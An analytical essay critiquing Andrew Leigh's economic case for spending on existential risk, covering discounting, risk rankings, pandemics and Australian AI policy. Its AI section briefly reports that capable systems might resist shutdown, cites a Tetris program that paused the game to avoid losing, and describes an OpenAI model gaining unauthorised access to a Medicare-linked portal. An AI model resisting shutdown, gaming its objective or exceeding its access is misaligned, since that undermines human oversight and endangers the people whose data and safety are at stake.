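Counting future people would justify spending on almost any precaution, and Shulman and Thornley think this is a reason for governments not to count them. If Newberry's cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives is right, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would save 100 million lives on average. At A$5.9 million each, those lives would be worth about 200 times Australia's annual output. A government that acted on such figures would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it.

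Shulman and Thornley therefore want people who care about the distant future to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They think this would achieve nearly as much, because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escape destroys humanity's future, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point. Refuges would do little for people alive today, so for these they would rely on what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. If each American paid $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

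The overlap is plausible, but the numbers in the example are invented, so "nearly as much" is a guess. Leigh uses both arguments without choosing between them. The argument about living people is much easier to present to a treasury, and it leads to a budget with an upper limit.

Hull misses that limit in *Weakness of economics of extinction* when he calls the cost of extinction infinite. He uses a burglary to explain that, in cost-benefit analysis, the value of preventing an event is its probability multiplied by its cost. The same calculation works for extinction. If each life is valued at A$5.9 million, the lives of all Australians are worth about A$160 trillion, so a 1 per cent chance of losing them is an expected loss of A$1.6 trillion.

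The "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) does involve an infinite loss. We have little experience of extreme events, so their estimated probability may fall only slowly as they get worse, a pattern known as a fat tail. An extra dollar also becomes more valuable as people get poorer. Suppose each tenfold fall in income is ten times less likely than the one before, but makes an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable. Each step then adds ten times as much as the one before to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, so the total has no limit.

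Weitzman avoids the infinity by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life. The answer then depends heavily on that value. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Leigh mentions the theorem as support for taking extreme risks seriously, but says that Jones's result does not rely on it.

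### Why governments spend so little

Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year. They put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019. Their figure for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, less than $100 million a year, rests on an estimate for 2020 and is probably far too low now. Some of the gaps are very cheap to fill. In 2017 the office that supports the treaty banning biological weapons had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

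To explain the shortfall, Leigh treats the probability of extinction, p, as depending on two stocks. Dangerous capability, A, is the power to cause a catastrophe, and defensive capacity, D, is the power to prevent or contain one. Risk rises with A and falls with D. Mitigation, M, can work through either:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first product is the effect of holding back dangerous capability, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The second is the effect of stronger defences, such as faster vaccine production. Both products are negative, so more mitigation reduces risk. But the marginal social benefit of mitigation exceeds the marginal private benefit (MSB(M) > MPB(M)). People stop paying once another dollar brings them less than a dollar's benefit, even if society as a whole would gain far more from it.

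Leigh puts no numbers into the model, so it cannot show how large the shortfall is. It also leaves out what people lose when a government holds back A, such as medicines that the same research would have produced. He gives five reasons for the gap between social and private benefit.

**Unborn people cannot vote, buy insurance or sue**, so they depend on the goodwill of people alive today. This is the only one of the five reasons that relies on the total view. It can't explain why the United States passes up Shulman and Thornley's package, since most of the benefit would go to living Americans, who can vote.

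**Countries can free-ride.** When one country reduces the risk, every country benefits, so each has reason to let others pay. Australia has about one three-hundredth of the world's people. Suppose a safeguard would cost it A$1 billion and save 30,000 lives around the world on average. About 100 of those lives would be Australian, valued at A$590 million in total, so an analyst who counted only Australians would reject the safeguard, even though all 30,000 lives are worth A$177 billion at the same rate.

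By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the United States would gain from their package even if no other country contributed, so free-riding is a weaker excuse for it to spend too little. Countries could still do more by sharing costs. A $1 trillion measure with the same effect as the package would be too expensive for Americans alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

**Markets reward capability more than safety.** A company keeps much of the profit from a more powerful product, but its safety research also protects its rivals and everybody else. Leigh says we are often "better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe". Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that slows down loses ground and the danger remains as its rivals carry on. Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research. The threat of lawsuits makes companies careful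 about ordinary accidents but does little to reduce existential risk, because nobody would be left to sue after extinction and no company could pay for even a small fraction of the loss.

**Nobody knows the probabilities.** Insurers can price house fires because about one house in 300 burns each year, but there is no such record for extinction. Leigh says the official estimate may therefore be too low, but it may also be too high, and uncertainty alone doesn't explain why governments spend too little. His stronger point is that any list of known risks will miss dangers nobody has thought of yet.

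Uncertainty also raises the expected risk when the best guess is tiny. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a risk is one in a million, but thinks it might be one in a thousand, should act as if it were about one in 10,000. That argument works for an asteroid, but it is much weaker for an estimate as high as one in six, because the true risk could also be far lower.

**Prevention wins few votes.** Responding to a pandemic puts a government on the news every night, while preventing one gives voters nothing to see. Voters also have little reason to study the subject, because one vote changes almost nothing. Of the five reasons, this one best fits the American case, where the benefits to living citizens seem large enough to justify the spending but the government still doesn't spend the money.

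### Easter Island and COVID-19

Leigh introduces these ideas with a story from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*. In the story, the people of Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, cut down their forests faster than the trees could grow back, lost the timber for their canoes and ignored the warning signs. Leigh presents this as the extinction of a small society.

The story has not held up well. In the version that Diamond helped to popularise, the population collapsed in the 1600s, before Europeans arrived. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested this with DNA from 15 islanders who probably lived before the 1860s. A sharp fall in population leaves traces in the DNA of later generations. The researchers simulated falls of 50 to 90 per cent, but none matched the islanders' DNA, which best fit a small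 population that kept growing. Smithsonian Magazine reported that Kathrin Nägele, a geneticist who wrote a commentary on the study, called it the "final nail in the coffin" of the collapse story.

The forests did disappear, though rats that arrived with the settlers may have contributed, and Moreno-Mayar and colleagues say they cannot measure the environmental damage from their data. But the islanders survived the deforestation. Their population collapsed in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took a third of them and smallpox reduced the rest to about 110 people. Their descendants still live on the island. Easter Island is therefore a poor example of extinction, or of a society destroying itself by putting off prevention.

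COVID-19 is a much better example, and Leigh uses it too. SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks had given governments warning, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked protective equipment and tests. Even after the pandemic, the United States added little spending on prevention. Shulman and Thornley report that a 2022 law on pandemic preparedness included only about $2 billion in new prevention spending, and that Congress dropped another $2.7 billion when it turned Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

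## How the argument ranks AI and other dangers

Leigh uses economics to explain why governments should spend more on prevention, but not to decide which danger they should tackle first. For that he returns to Ord's separate estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from each danger. AI that doesn't share human goals accounts for about 10 of Ord's 17 percentage points, and engineered pandemics for about 3. In the Australian Treasury's text of the lecture, Leigh says these two make up around three-quarters of all catastrophic risk.

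| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century | Range if the estimate is three times too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 3% to 30% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1% to 10% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003% to 0.0003% |

Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, reviewed Leigh's book in *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction* (Australian Book Review, 2022) and wanted a clearer account of how such guesses combine into one in six. The total comes mostly from adding them together. AI and engineered pandemics account for 13 percentage points, and nearly all the rest is Ord's allowance for other technologies and unforeseen dangers.

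The last column uses the margin of error that Ord suggests. Within that margin, AI and engineered pandemics could swap places, but both still rank above nuclear war and climate change.

### Risk and effort

The next dollar can sometimes do more good against a less probable danger than against the most probable one. In 2022 Leigh told Carroll that an asteroid has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity this century, and bioterrorism about a one-in-30 chance. He said governments already track asteroids fairly well, while ProMED, a network of doctors that picked up early signs of COVID-19, ran on $1 million a year. He compared this with charities, where the best can do 100 or even 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst.

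The figure for bioterrorism is too high, because Ord's one in 30 covers every kind of engineered pandemic, including laboratory accidents and weapons made by states. But bioterrorism would still rank above asteroids if its figure were much lower. If both dangers would kill everyone, removing the whole asteroid risk would save 8,000 people alive today on average, while cutting a one-in-30 risk by 1 percent would save 2.7 million.

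For similar reasons, Leigh rejects Elon Musk's idea of settling other planets. He told Carroll that settling them would cost far more than getting AI developers to coordinate, and that losing the Earth would be terrible even if some people lived elsewhere.

The same reasoning doesn't clearly put AI ahead of pandemics. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is three times his estimate for pandemics, so pandemics should come first if a dollar spent on them removes a share of the risk more than three times as large as a dollar spent on AI would. This is quite possible, because governments know how to build laboratories and stockpile protective equipment, and researchers have at least tried to estimate what such measures would achieve. Leigh offers no comparable figures for AI safety.

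### From the book to the lecture

The 2021 book has chapters on pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, AI and totalitarianism. Leigh told Carroll that he had hesitated most over including climate change. Weitzman persuaded him by arguing that there might be a one-in-ten chance of 6°C of warming and a one-in-100 chance of 10°C. Carroll doubted that even 10°C of warming could end humanity, and Ord also estimated the risk to be low.

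By 2026 Leigh had narrowed his case studies to AI and engineered pandemics. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent extinction, but it fits less well with his argument that prevention is worthwhile even if only living people count. A 5 per cent chance this century of a nuclear war that kills a billion people, for example, would mean 50 million expected deaths. Ord's one-in-1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war would mean 8 million, if the catastrophe killed everyone. Most of the reason to prevent nuclear war would then come from wars that humanity survives, which a ranking by extinction risk leaves out.

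The lecture also leaves out populism, which the book treats as both a danger itself and something that worsens all the others. In his Lowy Institute article, Leigh says the number of populist leaders in office has quintupled since 1990. He blames Donald Trump for raising the risks from nuclear weapons and climate change by leaving the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris agreement, and he expects an AI safety treaty would be impossible with populists in charge. Populists who become dictators could also bring about the totalitarian future that he adds to Ord's main concerns.

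Leigh doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but it could be large. If populism made every danger a tenth more likely, it would add about 1.7 percentage points to Ord's total, about eight times what nuclear war and climate change add together. On the book's premises, populism is a more serious omission from the lecture than either nuclear war or climate change.

Perhaps Leigh left it out because his remedies for it were the part of the book that reviewers liked least. He proposed that the United States adopt compulsory voting, weekend elections, independently drawn electoral boundaries and ranked-choice ballots. The political scientist Paul ’t Hart (2021), in *Welcome to the Titanic*, found a "glaring discrepancy between diagnosis and solutions". It reminded him of Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, which follows some 200 pages on climate catastrophe with two pages of tips about light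 bulbs and thermostats. Evans pointed out in Australian Book Review that Australia has had all these reforms for decades without getting the far-sighted government that Leigh wants. Evans was more forgiving than ’t Hart, though, and supported Leigh's proposals on specific dangers, such as a promise by nuclear states never to strike first.

The economist Joshua Gans, who had written an earlier book with Leigh, objected that democracies were in charge when these dangers arose, and that the calm, stoic politics Leigh recommends may be the opposite of the alarm these dangers call for. Christopher Coyne, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, argued that governments created the nuclear threat and tend to keep the powers they acquire in an emergency. Coyne's objection is strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for AI, which private companies are building.

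Evans's point is the hardest to answer, because Australia is the obvious place to look for the effects of Leigh's reforms. Leigh could reply that he never meant the reforms to work alone. His Lowy Institute article also calls for well-paid jobs in places that technology has hit and for wider access to education, which deal with the causes of populism more directly. But most governments already share these aims, and he doesn't show how much they would reduce any of the risks.

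### Artificial intelligence

Leigh worries that a very capable system could pursue a goal slightly different from what people want, and do so too effectively for anyone to correct it in time. Whatever its goal, such a system would have reason to gather resources and to resist being switched off, since it could achieve little once it was off. When Carroll asked why people couldn't just pull the plug, Leigh described a program trained to play Tetris that paused the game forever when it was about to lose. He also worries about AI that does obey its owners, because a company or government with a large enough lead could escape every ordinary check on its power.

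Leigh bases the size of the risk on a survey by Grace and colleagues (2025) of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues asked in three ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Leigh says that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents answered above 10 per cent. He must mean 10 per cent or more, because if 51 per cent had answered above 10 per cent, the median would also have been above 10 per cent.

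The survey supports Ord's ranking of AI as the largest danger better than it supports his estimate of the risk. A 5 per cent risk from AI is half of Ord's estimate but still higher than his figure for any other single danger. However, AI researchers are experts in building these systems and have no special record of predicting what societies will do with them. A change of wording could also halve the median, which suggests that many of them held no firm view.

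On ABC radio, Leigh cited the survey as showing a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence "ends the world" and said he wouldn't board a plane with those odds, according to the Australian Treasury's transcript. However, the researchers' answers also covered outcomes that people survive. The plane comparison also leaves out what AI might offer in return. Many patients accept a 5 per cent risk for an operation, though few passengers would accept one to get to Sydney. In another respect the comparison is too mild, because people can't individually opt out of the risk from superintelligence as they can refuse to board a plane.

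Leigh's first proposal is to slow, or at least scrutinise, the use of AI to build better AI. De Silva's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* described self-improving AI in May 2026 as theoretical so far, but developers already use their models in their own research. Leigh worries that a developer whose systems speed up its own research could get ahead before regulators or rivals can respond. In the Grace survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI matching human abilities.

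He also recommends "wise AI", a proposal by Johnson and colleagues (2026) for systems that recognise the limits of their knowledge and weigh other points of view. In 2022 he gave similar advice, that AI should be "observant, humble and altruistic". Such a system would probably be safe, but these phrases describe what safety researchers want, not how to achieve it. Developers would also have to tell real humility from a good imitation. Only 20 per cent of the researchers in the Grace survey thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for an AI system's decisions.

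Leigh's other proposals are more practical. He wants developers and governments to test models before release, have people try to make them misbehave, monitor them in use and study how they work inside. Countries can share much of this work through the international network of AI safety institutes, and Leigh thinks a country of Australia's size should become excellent at one thing, such as cyber security or evaluation, rather than attempt everything. Specializing is a sensible answer to free-riding, since a small country can contribute something that others would otherwise lack. But he doesn't choose the specialty, and he doesn't estimate what any of these measures would cost or how much it would reduce the risk.

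### Engineered pandemics

In nature, very deadly diseases tend to spread less easily than mild ones. Leigh fears that someone could deliberately create a disease that is both deadly and contagious. He says disaster could come from a laboratory accident, a state weapons programme or a terrorist attack.

The historical record gives little support for a risk as high as one in 30. Leigh cites Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), who found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. These attacks killed nine people and injured 806, 751 of them in one food-poisoning attack in Oregon. Leigh attributes the low death toll to the attackers' lack of skill rather than will, and argues that AI and cheaper biotechnology may be removing that obstacle. If he is right, the past is a poor guide, but the estimate then rests almost entirely on judgements about future technology. Even Millett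 and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of the chance of extinction is 2 per cent.

Leigh's model separates dangerous capability from defensive capacity, and his safeguards address both. Tighter control of risky research and materials would limit dangerous capability, while disease surveillance, rapid testing, vaccines and stronger public health systems would build defensive capacity. He also aims to deter states from developing biological weapons through better monitoring and credible penalties. A government that already has scientists, money and secrecy can get around controls that would stop a small group.

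Many of these defences would also help against natural outbreaks, so they would be worth having even if Ord's figure were far too high. Leigh's measures for AI share some of this advantage, since a model that has passed serious testing is also less likely to cause smaller accidents.

### The hazard-rate test

Leigh wants governments to assess how any frontier technology affects the hazard rate, as well as jobs and growth. The hazard rate is the chance that humanity ends in a given year, if it has survived until then. He says a society that doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made a much worse bargain than its national accounts suggest.

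His welfare formula shows how much worse. Suppose wellbeing stays at u every year and the hazard rate is a constant h. The chance of surviving to year t is then e^(−ht), so the hazard simply adds to the discount rate ρ and the formula reduces to:

W = u/(ρ + h)

The table shows how W changes if a new technology doubles the hazard from 0.18 per cent a year (equivalent to Ord's one in six) to 0.36 per cent. In the last column, the technology also raises wellbeing by a fifth by making people richer.

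| Discount rate on wellbeing | Change in W if only the hazard doubles | Change in W if wellbeing also rises by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −50% | −40% |
| 0.5% | −21% | −5% |
| 2% | −8% | +11% |
| 5% | −3% | +16% |

The same technology would be disastrous to someone who gives future wellbeing full weight but well worth having to someone who discounts it at 2 per cent, so Leigh's question can't replace the argument about discounting. His own view is near the top row, where only a very large benefit would justify even a small increase in the hazard. Raising the hazard from 0.18 to 0.19 per cent would reduce total future wellbeing by more than 5 per cent.

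No analyst could measure a change that small when the starting figure may be wrong by a factor of three or more. In practice, the test can only show whether a technology is likely to raise or lower the risk of extinction, and roughly by how much. That would still be useful, because most technologies would pass at once and officials could concentrate on the few that might not.

The example also assumes the change is permanent. A technology that doubles the hazard for ten years, after which it returns to 0.18 per cent, adds less than 2 percentage points to the total chance of extinction. AI might also increase one danger while reducing another, for instance by speeding up the search for vaccines, so the test has to include both effects.

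### Whether growth makes humanity safer

Leigh cites several economists who have put this trade-off into growth models. In a 2024 paper, Jones weighs faster growth from AI against a higher chance of extinction. The acceptable risk depends on η, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so enough growth can make up for a considerable risk. If η is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Someone who already has 90 per cent of the wellbeing that money could bring should then not accept more than a 10 per cent chance of extinction, even for unlimited wealth.

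Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in a second paper, on the economics of "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Under some of their assumptions, people would prefer that nobody developed the technology. Leigh compares the technology to a bridge that halves everyone's travel time but has a small chance of collapsing with everyone on it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) allow growth to reduce risk as well as raise it, because a richer society can afford more protection. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 0.18 per cent a year until it is rich enough to make itself safe. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is one in six. If growth is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk falls to about 9 per cent. But faster growth helps in this way only if the risk depends on how long the dangerous stage lasts. If each new invention brings its own risk,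 faster growth brings the same dangers sooner and leaves less time to prepare for them.

AI looks more like the second case, since much of the danger comes from building more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. Leigh concludes that the mix of innovation is what matters, and that governments should speed up safety relative to capability. He could also have used this work to support his enormous estimates of future lives, which depend on the risk falling sharply after a dangerous period. That could happen if a society grows rich enough to buy safety.

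### Leigh's record in office

On the morning of the lecture, ABC radio's Ryk Goddard asked whether it was contradictory to talk about existential threats while the government was approving so many gas projects that Australia could no longer meet its climate targets. Leigh replied that the government was Australia's most ambitious ever on climate, and that renewables would rise from a third of the electricity grid at the start of the decade to four-fifths by its end. He then said his lecture was about outcomes that end the species. He did not address the gas projects. Ord's low estimate of the risk from climate change gives Leigh some reason to rank it lower, but Leigh had told Carroll that even a very small chance of runaway warming strengthened the case for cutting emissions.

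His main speeches on AI and productivity around that time also leave out the hazard question. In the Australian Treasury's *AI for the underdog* (2026), a speech from 6 May, he asks how AI can help small firms compete and avoid getting locked into one supplier. Nine days later, in the Australian Treasury's *The diffusion dividend* (2026), he argues that Australia will gain most by spreading AI through ordinary workplaces. The omission is understandable, because helping a café with its invoices poses little danger to humanity. But wider use brings more revenue to the companies that build frontier models, and by Leigh's own account such rewards are why AI capabilities advance faster than safety.

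In *What Should AI Love?* (2026), an October speech at the National Press Club, Leigh still gave one sentence to the warning that rogue superintelligence could end humanity, then said that Australia's AI Safety Institute was working on this and other dangers. He spent most of the speech on loneliness, AI companions and the values that AI should have. In November he told ABC Radio Brisbane, in an interview he posted as *Transcript* (2026), that frontier models came largely from the United States and China, and that Australian companies should build products on them. That concentration limits what Australia can do about dangerous capability, though it can still set conditions for companies that want to operate there.

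The government has begun to do so, but the main decisions were not Leigh's. It first planned mandatory rules for AI, then fell back on existing laws, and de Silva reports that Leigh was among the senior Labor figures who favoured a light touch. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, announced the safety institute in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) calls Charlton the government's chief champion of AI. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, created an Office of AI in his department and promised national standards (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*). Leigh's name is on a joint Australian Government statement of AI safety priorities, and Capital Brief reports that his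 role is to examine how consumer law can deal with AI risks.

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The breach prompted the largest change, a new regulator and mandatory standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, which Albanese announced on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure during development and use, and report incidents quickly, with significant penalties for failing to comply. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that they will have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety plans.

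The plan still needs legislation. It includes the independent testing and monitoring that Leigh recommended in May, and it replaces the light-touch approach he had earlier supported. The announced requirements omit the first measure on his list, a limit on using AI to build better AI.
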